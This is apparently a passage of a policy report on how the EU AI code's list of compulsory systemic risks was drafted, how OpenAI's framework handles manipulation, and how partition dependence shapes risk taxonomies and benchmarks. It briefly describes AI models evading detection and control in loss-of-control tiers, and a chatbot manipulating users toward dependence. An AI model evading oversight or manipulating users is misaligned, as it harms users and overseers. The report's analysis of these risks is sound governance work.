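The experts also gave their criteria for choosing the five. They favoured risks that could happen quickly, set off other harms or prove irreversible, and risks that could let a few people cause great damage. They also favoured risks that major international frameworks recognised and that a company could assess with methods that existed or could reasonably be developed. The first draft had used speed as a neutral description, but it now counted towards selecting a risk. The assessment criterion resembles OpenAI's rule that a harm must be measurable.

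Discrimination stayed on the list in this round. Its entry excluded deliberate misuse, so it covered accidental harm, such as a biased model rejecting large numbers of people in automated decisions. But the manipulation entry had narrowed to harms such as election interference and coordinated campaigns, and no longer mentioned declining trust in the media.

In the third draft, of March 2025, the experts moved discrimination to an appendix of risks "for potential consideration". This list also included risks to critical infrastructure, free expression, privacy, financial stability, democratic processes and the environment, and Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* called it "shockingly broad". The final text kept the remaining four risks compulsory and changed the procedure for everything else.

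| Version | Risks every signing company must cover | Other risks |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyber offence, weapons, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation, discrimination | Companies may add more |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyber offence, weapons, loss of human oversight, manipulation, discrimination | Companies must consider a second list |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyber offence, weapons, loss of control, manipulation | An appendix offers risks for potential consideration |
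| Final text, July 2025 | Cyber offence, weapons, loss of control, manipulation | Companies must search for other risks and keep those that qualify |

The four compulsory risks in the final code cover malicious and accidental harm. Manipulation can be diffuse, but the code defines it as strategic, so someone or something must be aiming at an effect. Discrimination, which is no longer compulsory, was the only compulsory risk that was typically both accidental and diffuse. None of the final four is mainly about structural harm.

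### What companies must do about the four

In the final text, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the four "specified" risks have these meanings:

- Weapons: a model helps to bring about a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack or accident.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence: a model enables large and sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure.
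- Harmful manipulation: a model enables the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

A company has to write scenarios for each of these, gather evidence from outside its laboratory, and test the model with methods at least as good as the state of the art. It then works out how the model could lead to the harm and estimates the probability and severity, using either numbers or words such as "moderate". After release, the company keeps collecting information about the model's capabilities and effects.

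The company must also decide in advance how much risk is acceptable. For each specified risk, it sets tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the model's present level. For example, a company might set a tier at the point where a model could help someone with basic laboratory training make a known pathogen. If a new model scores just below that tier, the score alone doesn't justify releasing it. The company has to leave a safety margin because the tests may have missed some of the model's ability and the safeguards may fail.

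If the risk is unacceptable, the company has to hold back, restrict or withdraw the model, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment. It must send a report on the model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these rules, before putting the model on the market. It also has to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached.

Companies choose their own tiers but have to justify them. The second draft called for tiers on a fixed scale, comparable across companies, where possible. The final rule on tiers does not require this, so two companies can both comply while accepting quite different amounts of risk.

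### How another risk gets in

A company also has to look for systemic risks beyond the four. The procedure has three steps:

1. List risks the model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The company must draw on a set of examples that includes discrimination, privacy, mental health, the environment and concentration of power.
2. Analyse the nature of each risk and what gives rise to it, such as biased behaviour or a large number of business users.
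3. Decide which of them are systemic.

In the last step, the code treats three characteristics as essential: the risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale. Six others "contribute": the risk grows with capability, grows with reach, moves fast, cascades, is hard to reverse, or lets a few people or events do disproportionate damage. The code has no formula for weighing these six.

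A model that recruiters across Europe use to screen job applications might mark down applicants from one ethnic group. Discrimination is among the code's examples, so the company that developed the model has to put it on its initial list. If thousands of employers rely on the model, the harm plausibly affects the market and spreads at scale. But if the company finds that a much weaker model is just as biased, it can argue that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities, and drop it.

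Concentration of power, a structural harm, might pass that test more easily. A model that could do most of a company's office work might let a few businesses dominate a market, which a weaker model could not do. But the code covers risks "stemming from the model", and a developer could reply that the outcome will depend on its customers' choices and competition policy.

Any other risk that qualifies under the code is treated nearly the same as the four it specifies. The only formal difference is that a company can use another standard of acceptability if measurable tiers don't suit the risk. The code is more open to diffuse harms than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework because it doesn't exclude a risk merely for developing slowly or being hard to measure.

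However, the company decides whether to include a risk, and it has a reason not to, since every extra risk means more scenarios, more tests and another way for a release to go wrong. As a partial check, companies must record the key decisions in their risk assessments, show them to the AI Office on request, and take account of relevant information that the office sends them or publishes. An official who suspected that companies were dismissing discrimination too easily could therefore at least make them respond to the evidence.

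### The argument for ranking

The experts had both a legal and a practical reason for putting rights risks lower. Spelled out, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
2. If much weaker models pose a risk to the same degree, it is not specific to those capabilities.
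3. Weaker models can already discriminate, expose personal data and produce abusive images, so these risks should not be on the compulsory list.
4. Other laws deal with them.
5. Leaving them off therefore costs little protection, and companies can concentrate on the dangers that only the strongest models bring.

The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter reaffirmed this focus when they published the final text. They had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, and they urged the Commission to limit the duties to risks specific to frontier capabilities.

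The first three steps concern what the law means, and the fourth concerns whether people are safe without the code. If the first three are right, a gap in another law doesn't make discrimination a systemic risk, and the EU would have to fix that other law. If they are wrong, the existence of other laws is a poor reason to leave discrimination out, because laws across the EU already forbid hacking and biological attacks, and both are on the compulsory list.

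The legal argument depends mostly on the word "specific", which can mean two things. On a strict reading, only the strongest models pose the risk, which would exclude cyber offence because criminals can get help from weaker models too. On a looser reading, it is enough that the strongest models make the risk substantially worse. The experts' list fits only the looser reading, since its cyber entry covers models that significantly lower the barriers for attackers or increase the damage they can do. Whether discrimination qualifies then depends on what happens to bias as models improve.

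CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) cites research that found larger models could be more prejudiced against speakers of African American English even as they got better at understanding the dialect. This undermines the idea that rights risks are unrelated to capability, though one result about one dialect can't establish that the most advanced models discriminate more overall. A company that finds the same pattern in its own model would have a hard time arguing that the risk isn't specific.

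### Scale and the gaps in other laws

CDT's broader objection was that scale is itself a source of risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a biased model wrongly rejects 2 per cent of one bank's 50,000 loan applicants, or 1,000 people. If 200 banks of the same size use the model, it wrongly rejects 200,000, and someone it rejects at one bank will probably meet the same error at the next. The Act itself recognises, as CDT pointed out, that systemic risks increase with a model's reach as well as its capabilities.

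This is a good reason to regulate the bias, but a weaker reason to put it on this list, because a cheap, mediocre model can also reach 200 banks. Under the Act's definition, reach is one way a risk can have a significant impact on the EU market, but the risk must still be specific to high-impact capabilities. CDT rightly called this condition a second hurdle, on top of the threshold a model has to cross before any of these duties apply, but the hurdle comes from the Act's own wording.

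CDT's argument about the other laws was stronger. CDT quotes the third draft's explanation that the risks were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", and goes through them in turn.

Most of the Act's protections for fundamental rights apply to AI systems, the products that companies build on top of models. They don't cover a product that is neither high-risk nor subject to special transparency rules, however powerful its underlying model. If the product is high-risk, as recruitment software usually is, its maker has to manage risks to rights, but only those it can reasonably reduce through the product's design or by providing technical information. CDT argued that bias originating in the underlying model wouldn't be covered by this rule. That probably goes too far, because the maker of a recruitment tool can test its results and switch to another model. But the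 maker can't retrain a model it doesn't own, and the third draft didn't require the model's developer to tell it what had been done to detect bias.

The remaining laws have narrower gaps. A duty to assess the impact on fundamental rights covers public authorities but only some private organisations. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, regulators decide case by case whether a model contains personal data. The Digital Services Act requires assessments of risks to rights, but only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest "gatekeeper" companies, does not require them to assess risks to rights.

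The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, compared general-purpose models to car engines to argue for dealing with problems in the model. Regulators set safety standards for an engine rather than separately certifying each type of vehicle built around it. The comparison works well for a defect that every product inherits, but less well for a harm that depends on use, since the same model might be harmless in a recipe app and discriminatory in a hiring tool.

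CDT also argued that the draft made the EU an outlier, because the 2025 International AI Safety Report had listed privacy and environmental risks as systemic. But that report uses "systemic" in its broad sense, which doesn't determine the term's meaning in EU law. CDT's better point was that the Act itself mentions harmful bias and discrimination among the risks that international approaches have identified.

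### The protests and the final text

Some of the politicians who negotiated the Act agreed with CDT. In March 2025 they wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. Their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) objected that assessing various risks to rights and democracy was "now suddenly entirely voluntary", and said this was never the intention of their agreement.

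The negotiators' letter is good evidence of what they intended, but it can't change the wording they agreed to. "Entirely voluntary" was also too strong, because according to CDT, companies had to consider the risks on the second list where they were reasonably foreseeable, and select any that were specific to high-impact capabilities. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) added in its preamble that a gap in the code would not relieve companies of their duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. Still, a company could easily have ignored discrimination.

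According to the 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025), written for groups that had taken part in the drafting, outside assessors would examine only the risks a company had identified. Companies could also refuse to share information about unselected risks with businesses building on their models. The groups also argued that the code would make a poor basis for future technical standards, because it mentioned fundamental rights only for information and did not indicate where an investigation should start.

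Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* objected to the compulsory risks for a different reason, warning that the third draft's selection would exclude smaller developers and researchers. A longer list would presumably have made that problem worse, so the experts could not have satisfied all their critics by adding entries.

The final text met the main procedural complaint and few of the others:

| Objection | Outcome in the final text |
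|---|---|
| Companies could treat rights risks as optional | Largely met. They must search for such risks and keep any that qualify |
| Discrimination belongs on the compulsory list | Not met. It is one of the examples a company must draw on |
| Harm that comes from scale should count | Partly met. Reach supports inclusion, but the risk must still be specific to high-impact capabilities |
| Outsiders examine only the risks a company has identified | Not met for evaluators with access after release |
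| Companies should publish their assessments by default | Not met. They publish summaries where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks |

The first change matters because the final text lets critics ask why a company concluded that widespread discrimination was not systemic. Under the third draft, their complaint would have been that the company had not selected that risk. The AI Office can now demand the company's reasoning, but the public often can't see it, because the published summary need not include everything the office sees.

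### Manipulation beside weapons

OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework three months before the final code made manipulation compulsory. Its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, meant to satisfy the law in the EU and California, covers all four of the EU's risks. For three of them OpenAI describes tiers of increasing danger. The first tier in each is fairly mild. The upper two are roughly these:

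| Risk | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws | Breaks into many well-defended critical systems through unknown flaws, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from only a goal |
| Weapons | Gives novices meaningful help in making known biological or chemical threats | Lets experts develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the production of a biological one without human help |
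| Loss of control | Matches human experts on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection | Surpasses the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can't rule out that it is evading control |
| Harmful manipulation | None | None |

OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of the first three risks, but is still in the "early stages" of working out how to assess manipulation. In the section that should contain the tiers, OpenAI describes none. It gives only a short paragraph, calling its approach exploratory and saying that "this risk tier" may change substantially. It thinks system-level measures such as monitoring after release may work better than testing a model beforehand.

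That appears to conflict with the code. A company can replace measurable tiers with other criteria only for risks outside the four the code specifies, and manipulation is one of the four. The code also requires a company to estimate the probability and severity of every risk it identifies. OpenAI's published text meets neither requirement. However, OpenAI describes the document as a public summary, and the code entitles the AI Office to an unredacted framework, which may contain more. If that version includes tiers for propaganda, it would be strange for OpenAI to withhold them while publishing its tiers for cyberweapons and pathogens.

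OpenAI's definition is also narrower than the code's. The code covers distorted beliefs as well as behaviour, with special attention to long exchanges in which people don't realise a model is influencing them. OpenAI's general definition mentions only behaviour, and its examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns, which are mostly things a malicious customer does. A chatbot that gradually steers lonely users towards dependence on it, without any such campaign, fits these examples poorly.

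The framework's general measure of severe harm is similarly slanted toward single incidents. It includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses "arising from a single incident", the same figures as in California's law. OpenAI presents these as examples rather than limits, but manipulation that shifts millions of opinions over a year may never produce a single incident that can be counted.

Google DeepMind went further than OpenAI. Two months after the final code, it published a manipulation threshold that gives its staff a level of ability to test for before release. The threshold leaves out much of what the code covers because it depends on misuse and severe harm. A model that misled people without anyone directing it to, or that did moderate damage to very many people, might never reach it. Microsoft's framework of February 2025, which predates the final code, had no manipulation threshold.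 The code may have prompted Google DeepMind's addition, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

### A name on the list or the start of measurement

A sceptic would say that OpenAI includes manipulation in name only. Under its framework, OpenAI doesn't release a model whose remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level, but it has published no such level for manipulation. Uncertainty can't fully explain the omission, because OpenAI wrote down all three of its loss-of-control tiers even though it calls most of them exploratory.

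A more charitable reading is that OpenAI has begun to work on a risk that nobody yet measures well. Its treatment of nuclear weapons offers some support for this, because it shows that OpenAI leaves gaps even where it plainly takes the danger seriously. Nuclear weapons are also part of a specified risk, but OpenAI's weapons tiers name only biological and chemical threats because so much of the relevant nuclear knowledge is classified.

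OpenAI's argument for monitoring is also partly right. Someone running an influence operation may use hundreds of accounts to produce posts that each look innocent. A company can spot that pattern in real use, but no test of a single conversation would reveal it. However, monitoring starts only after the model is released, which may be too late if an election is a week away. It also needs a standard for how much manipulation is too much, and OpenAI has published none. MediaLaws cites Romania, where the authorities annulled an election after accusations that pro-Russian campaigns had used TikTok to influence it, and the decision caused a backlash. If people can't agree on whether manipulation decided a past election, a company will not find it easy to judge manipulation by its own users either.

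Testing before release is at least possible for the one-to-one persuasion that the code emphasises. A company could have its model and a skilled human each talk to volunteers for 20 minutes about a real choice, such as whether to give part of their payment to a charity. It could then set a tier at the point where the model changes twice as many choices as the human. These figures are invented, and the weakness of such a tier is that a model that sways only one voter in a hundred would show little effect in a laboratory but could decide a close election if it reached every voter. The test would still be better than nothing, and the code allows companies to combine capability tiers with estimates of the wider risk.

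The firms that signed the code discuss these problems in a taskforce that the AI Office chairs. In March 2026 they considered how to identify manipulation scenarios, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. At their July meeting, the AI Office discussed how information about real-world use could help assess systemic risks. According to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, such information could complement pre-release evaluations, a more modest role than OpenAI gives it.

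For now, the sceptical reading fits OpenAI's published framework better, since the framework doesn't specify any test result on manipulation that would delay a model. Listing manipulation in the code has still changed OpenAI's position. In 2025 it could drop persuasion by rewriting its own criteria, but leaving out a manipulation tier now visibly departs from a code it has agreed to follow, and the Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2026. OpenAI has promised to reassess the framework at least once every 12 months. If it adds a manipulation tier with tests, that would be good evidence for the charitable reading, while another paragraph about early stages would count heavily against it.

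## How research taxonomies and checklists spread attention across categories

OpenAI and the experts behind the EU code kept their compulsory lists short so that a few dangers would get most of the attention. Many academic researchers instead try to list every proposed harm, usually without ranking them. A long list leaves out less, but it can still affect priorities. When people divide money or probability among headings, they tend towards equal shares, even if the headings are arbitrary. Psychologists call this partition dependence. If it affects people who manage AI risk, splitting one harm into three headings, or merging three into one, could shift effort without anyone arguing for the change.

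### Experiments with money and probability

Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005), in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, asked graduate students to divide a university's financial aid among families grouped by income. One group saw five brackets for incomes up to $75,000 a year and one for everything above, while the other saw one bracket up to $75,000 and five above it. The researchers told the students that the brackets were arbitrary and that they could give any bracket nothing or everything. The first group gave 95.9 per cent of the aid to families on $75,000 or less, and the second gave them 47.7 per cent. The second group still gave the poorest bracket more than an equal sixth of the aid, but richer families received over half the money, apparently because they filled five of the six rows.

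In another of their studies, people divided a hypothetical donation among one international charity and four local ones. When all five appeared in a single list, the international charity got 21 per cent on average. When the four local charities were grouped under one "local" heading, it got 55 per cent. People seem to have divided the money among the top-level headings first, and then within them.

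Probability estimates show a similar pattern. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, argued that people start by treating every listed event as equally likely and then adjust too little for what they know. In five studies, they found this bias for separate events and for quantities on a continuous scale. It was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it.

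People can show this effect even when they gain from being accurate. The Journalist's Resource, which summarises research for reporters, describes an experimental market in which people traded on events such as the temperature in Münster, Germany. Prices ran from 0 to 1 and served as estimates of probability. Traders priced a temperature between 20 and 23.9 degrees at 0.354 and one above 24 degrees at 0.496, a total of 0.85. When a single contract covered everything above 20 degrees, its price was only 0.707.

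Companies also appear to spread their budgets too evenly. Bardolet, Fox and Lovallo (2011), in *Corporate Capital Allocation*, used archival data to show that firms with several businesses tilt investment towards equal amounts for each unit. They also asked experienced managers to divide capital within a hypothetical firm, and the allocations varied with how the firm's divisions and subdivisions were drawn. Nobody could lobby these managers, so lobbying by the heads of weak divisions, which economists had usually blamed for the even spread, seems not to be the whole explanation.

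This evidence comes closest to the task of setting a safety budget, because the managers were dividing money among the parts of an organisation. No known experiment has studied officials or company staff who set priorities for AI risk.

### A formula for the pull towards equality

A simple formula expresses the idea:

share = a(1/n) + (1 − a)w

Here n is the number of categories, and w is the considered weight, the share someone would give a category if they judged it only on its merits. The pull towards equality, a, ranges from 0 for someone who ignores the headings to 1 for someone who gives every category an equal share.

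Suppose, using invented numbers, that an official believes AI-assisted pandemics deserve half of a safety budget (w = 50 per cent), and that the pull towards equality is 0.6.

- Two categories: 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 50% = 50%
- Four categories: 0.6 × 25% + 0.4 × 50% = 35%
- Twelve categories: 0.6 × 8.3% + 0.4 × 50% = 25%

The official's opinion of pandemics never changes, but their share of the budget halves as the list grows from two categories to twelve.

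The same arithmetic helps a harm that would otherwise get almost nothing. If the official thinks a slow loss of privacy deserves 2 per cent, giving it one of the twelve headings raises its share to 5.8 per cent. A merged framework with many headings would therefore tend to shift effort from the harms its users consider most important to those they consider least important. This is a serious drawback for people who think a tail risk accounts for most of the expected harm, but people who think diffuse harms are unfairly neglected might welcome it.

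The formula is only a rough guide. Fitting it to the student-aid results gives a pull towards an equal split of about 0.72, and an impossible considered weight of 129 per cent for poorer families. Students who saw a single bracket above $75,000 gave it 4.1 per cent, though a pull of 0.72 implies at least 12 per cent. They seem to have ranked the brackets by need and given each one less than the one before, rather than mixing their own view with an equal split. Someone who ranked AI harms this way might still give the lowest-ranked harm very little attention.

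### How well the findings hold up

The student-aid result held up when Xing, Williams and colleagues (2020) repeated the study in *Partition dependence in financial aid distribution to income categories*. They tested 121 people at Wesleyan University, where students had been protesting about financial aid and might have had firm opinions. The shares for poorer families were 94.7 and 49.4 per cent, almost the same as in the original. People who received aid themselves were slightly more generous to poorer families, but there was no sign that the brackets influenced them less.

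In a second experiment, Xing and colleagues showed 98 people both sets of brackets and had them assign themselves to one based on whether their student number was odd or even. Everyone could see that the choice was arbitrary, but the effect was still clear. Telling readers at the front of a taxonomy that its headings have no special meaning may therefore do little to reduce the effect.

*Diversification bias and partition dependence* (Li, 2022), a larger replication with 607 Americans online, found weaker effects. The gap between groups fell from 3.54 standard deviations in the original student-aid study to 2.12, which is still very large, and from 1.34 to 0.43 in the charity study. Leonardo Cohen reviewed the plan for this replication in Peer Community in Registered Reports' *Testing the replicability of diversification bias and partition dependence* (2022). He suspected that an unsuitable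 statistical test had inflated the original figure, and warned that the task would feel more hypothetical to an online panel than to students dividing aid at their own university.

One of the original experiments did not replicate. In three experiments with 300 participants, Zax, Bass and colleagues let people choose sweets from bowls that grouped the varieties in different ways, and found no clear evidence that the grouping affected their choices. They did not dispute partition dependence in general, and choosing a few sweets to eat is very different from dividing a budget.

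Headings can shift people's judgements, but it is less clear whether they also change how people act. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated a set of experiments from 2003. In one, people read part of a recommendation letter and estimated the candidate's chance of getting a job. The median estimate was 40 per cent when the wording suggested two outcomes, success or failure, and 23 per cent when it suggested a comparison with every other applicant. With 603 participants, Ding and Feldman mostly confirmed these shifts in judgement, though the effects were weaker. They found no consistent support for the result of the one experiment in which people had to choose whether to take a bet. For AI, this suggests we can be more confident that headings affect what people write in a risk assessment than what they do afterwards.

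Expertise may not offer much protection against this effect. In a study of wine choices, Fox and colleagues found a weaker effect among people with more experience of wine, but Li could not reproduce the difference. Xing and colleagues also describe a study in which doctors and other primary-care providers were less likely to choose aggressive treatments when these appeared as one group than when they appeared separately. AI specialists know much more about AI than most people, but nobody has much experience of AI catastrophes, so experts may well have to rely on the list in front of them.

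### What the taxonomies would do to an equal split

The MIT AI Risk Repository is one of the largest academic inventories. Its compilers extract each risk from existing frameworks and classify it by cause and by domain. The causal classification records whether a human or an AI system is responsible, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it happens before or after release. There are seven domains: harm to society, the economy and the environment; deliberate misuse; the failures and limits of AI systems; discrimination and toxic content; misinformation; privacy and security; and the ways people interact with AI, such as relying on it too much. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) used a version with 967 risks from 43 frameworks, and the repository keeps growing. It doesn't rank the domains or calculate a total score.

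Other researchers divide the subject quite differently. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) compares several taxonomies. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* has 13 categories, including democracy, power and warfare. Hendrycks and colleagues divide catastrophic risks into malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AI. Chin lists six risks: weapons, cyber offence, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental risk and geopolitical risk. Chin chose the first three because leading companies already test for them, and added the others because they had different combinations of characteristics and more people were coming to see them as credible.

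The table below shows the share of attention structural harm would get if attention were split equally across headings. The shares are approximate because deciding which headings are mainly structural takes some judgement.

| List | Headings | Mainly structural headings | Structural share of an equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT repository, by domain | 7 | Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 14% |
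| *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks* | 13 | At least democracy, economy, environment, governance and power | 38% or more |
| Chin | 6 | Environmental and geopolitical risk | 33% |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 4 | AI race | 25% |
| EU code, compulsory risks | 4 | None | 0% |

Suppose an official thinks structural harm deserves 20 per cent of a budget and has the same pull of 0.6 as before. She would give it about 17 per cent using the MIT domains and about 31 per cent using the 13-category taxonomy. The example uses invented figures, but it shows how choosing between two respectable lists could nearly double the money for one kind of harm.

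Much of the variation is legitimate. Researchers studying harm to society will naturally have more headings for it than lawyers identifying risks specific to the most powerful models. A list becomes risky when someone uses it for a purpose its makers didn't intend, such as dividing up staff.

How people divide their effort also depends on which level of a taxonomy they see. Misinformation accounts for about 6 per cent of the entries in the MIT repository, and overreliance and loss of human agency for about 7 per cent. Each is also one of seven domains, so each would get 14 per cent of people's effort if they split it evenly by domain. Socioeconomic and environmental harm would also get 14 per cent, although it accounts for 18 per cent of entries. The charity experiment suggests that people who see the seven domains first will tend to split their effort evenly among them, however many entries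 each contains.

Neither number measures importance. The number of entries mostly reflects how many frameworks mentioned a risk and how finely their authors divided it. Changing the categories can also change the totals, even without any psychological effect. Rao and colleagues sorted one set of risks under the MIT domains and again under an older DeepMind taxonomy with no heading for system failures. Discrimination and toxicity made up 44 per cent of the risks under the MIT domains. The nearest equivalent in the DeepMind taxonomy made up over 62 per cent, because many of the technical failures could not be placed anywhere else.

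### Benchmarks that turn categories into scores

A taxonomy has more direct influence when researchers turn it into a test. AIR 2024, which Yi Zeng and colleagues drew from government regulations and company policies, has 314 narrow categories under four broad headings: system and operational risks, content safety risks, societal risks, and legal and rights risks. The test based on it, AIR-Bench 2024, measures how often a model refuses 5,694 prompts, about 18 per category. Although its designers did not rank the categories, a simple average over the prompts gives more weight to a harm that is divided into more of them.

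AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, has 12 hazard categories. One covers weapons that can cause mass casualties, and the others range from violent crime to defamation and unqualified professional advice. Each system gets an overall grade from poor to excellent, on a five-step scale, based on how often it gives unacceptable answers compared with reference models.

A pooled failure rate can hide a serious weakness in one category. Suppose a test has 12 equal-sized categories of prompts. Model A gives unacceptable answers to half of the weapons prompts and handles everything else perfectly, so its overall failure rate is 50 ÷ 12, or 4.2 per cent. Model B fails 5 per cent of the prompts in every category. Model A gets the better score, although most people would consider it far more dangerous. Publishing results for each category solves this problem only for readers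 who look beyond the headline grade, whereas a limit on the share of weapons prompts a model may fail would solve it for everyone.

Such tests also send a model a request and judge the answer, which suits malicious harm and some accidental harm, such as bad medical advice. This method suits structural harm much less, because a company that uses AI to dominate a market may never send a request that any model ought to refuse. None of AILuminate's 12 categories is mainly structural. AIR-Bench has a heading for societal risks, but it can only test whether a model will help a user bring them about.

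### Checklists for researchers

Checklists are meant to make authors think about harm while they can still change their work. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, requires one with every paper. Authors answer each question with "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and give a short justification, and the conference does not score the answers. Most of the questions cover topics such as reproducibility, statistics and the treatment of human subjects, but one covers effects on society. For that question, the conference asks authors to consider harms that could arise when the technology works as intended, when it gives wrong results, and when people misuse it.

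That division is close to the split between structural, accidental and malicious harm. It covers all three briefly, but an author can discuss whichever is easiest and stop there. Someone presenting a better image generator can mention deepfakes and answer "yes" without considering what the technology might do to illustrators' jobs. A separate question covers safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse, so malicious harm gets an extra prompt that structural harm does not.

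*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) includes a checklist for tail risks called an "x-risk sheet." Its questions cover how a piece of research would reduce existential risk, which hazards it affects directly, and which contributing factors it affects indirectly. Researchers also describe a scenario in which the work could prevent a disaster. Other questions cover whether the work would also speed up general AI capabilities and whether competitive pressure would discourage people from using it. There is no total score, and no single answer settles whether the research is worthwhile.

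The sheet avoids the problem of equal shares because it covers only existential risk, so common harms can't crowd out a rare disaster. Its questions on competition and indirect effects cover structural causes, but only as far as they bear on existential risk. Its weakness is that researchers can nearly always invent a scenario in which their work prevents an existential catastrophe, and nobody can check it. An author who used only this sheet would also never have to mention more common harms, such as a biased loan model.

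Forms of this kind work only if people fill them in properly, and developers often leave the risk section out of model cards, the short documents that describe an AI model and its limitations. Rao and colleagues collected 461,181 model cards from Hugging Face in July 2024. Only 64,116 had a section on risks or limitations, and in 52,983 of those the developers had left the template's request for information in place. After removing copies, the researchers had 2,672 cards with distinct text about risk. The share of cards with any risk section had fallen from 17 per cent in 2022 to 14 per cent in July 2024.

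Many of these models are small variations on someone else's, so copying an existing section is often reasonable. Model cards are also largely voluntary, whereas a conference can reject a paper that lacks a checklist. But the requirement only ensures that authors answer the questions, and an author in a hurry may paste in the same paragraph every year.

### Developers, researchers and recorded incidents

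Rao and colleagues catalogued 2,863 distinct risks from those cards. They compared what developers wrote with the MIT repository, which represents researchers' views, and with 869 cases in the AI Incident Database, which collects news reports of harm involving AI.

| Domain | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 44% | About 40% together with system failures | 27% |
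| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 37% | See above | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Developers wrote overwhelmingly about accidental harm, which makes sense because people who build and test a model know where it fails. Their entries could be very specific, such as poor results on texts longer than 128 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) or a bias towards female anime characters. They wrote little about misuse, although fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone made up 15 per cent of incidents. One developer warned that a video model "outputs realistic faces", which is too general to help anyone prevent a deepfake.

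Researchers paid far more attention to structural harm. Rao and colleagues considered this forward-looking rather than misplaced, since such harm takes longer to appear and is less likely to make the news. They were more critical of the gap in misuse and misinformation, which they described as a blind spot for both groups. The evidence supports this for developers, but the gap in misuse is modest for researchers, at 17 per cent of entries against 22 per cent of incidents. Rao and colleagues also used a language model, GPT-4o, to sort much of the material. Its labels matched the repository's own 83 per cent of the time, and many of the disagreements involved misuse and misinformation. They noted that these categories overlap, so some of the disagreements weren't really errors.

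A larger problem is that the three columns count different things. An ideal taxonomy would list each harm once, however often it happens. A million voice-cloning scams could fill an incident database but would need only one entry in a taxonomy. A gap between the two columns therefore doesn't show that researchers have overlooked anything.

Incident counts are also a poor guide to severity. The database counts a warehouse robot that burst a can of bear spray and injured workers as one incident, and an image search in which the first female "CEO" was a Barbie doll as another. An AI-assisted pandemic that killed a million people could also count as one incident, about 0.1 per cent of the total, and until one happens its share is zero. If people using a framework divided their effort according to these percentages, they would neglect tail risks almost completely and give structural harm about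 4 per cent of their attention.

Asking experts to rank the domains could account for severity and for harms that haven't happened yet. But a survey that asked them to divide 100 points among seven domains would be subject to the bias that Fox and Clemen found. Researchers could test for this by giving half of the experts the seven domains and the other half a version that split misuse into fraud, cyberattacks and weapons. If misuse got many more points in total in the second version, the results would reflect the design of the questionnaire as much as the experts' beliefs.

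### Whether an inventory has to set priorities

People who compile these lists can reply that they never meant to set priorities. Irigoyen and colleagues explain that risk management first identifies what could go wrong, then analyses how likely and how severe it is. An inventory belongs to the first step and is meant to prevent omissions. On this view, the MIT repository can give discrimination and rogue AI similar prominence without implying that they deserve similar priority.

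Research on probability supports part of this reply, that a separate entry protects a harm from neglect. Fox and Clemen connected their findings to a 1978 result called pruning bias. Psychologists showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start. When the psychologists removed some of the reasons, people moved too little of the probability to the branch for "all other problems". A harm that a framework leaves under "other" is likely to get too little weight in the same way. A separate entry matters most for harms that lack obvious victims or a recent disaster, including tail risks and diffuse harms.

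The reply is weaker once someone uses the inventory to make decisions. A regulator with seven domains and 14 staff will be tempted to assign two people to each, and a benchmark has to combine its categories to produce a grade. Later steps, such as scoring each risk for likelihood and impact, can correct the balance, but the scorers usually work from the same headings.

An equal split can be reasonable. Someone who knows almost nothing about several risks has little reason to favour one of them, and the first person to work on a neglected harm may achieve more than the fiftieth person to work on a popular one. These are good reasons to spread effort, but not to let the number of headings decide how far to spread it. An organisation could keep a long inventory of harms and budget separately, drafting one budget from a few broad groups and another from a finer division. Where the two differed,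 its staff would have to explain which one they believed and why.

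## How scoring slow harms and rare disasters on one scale changes their rank

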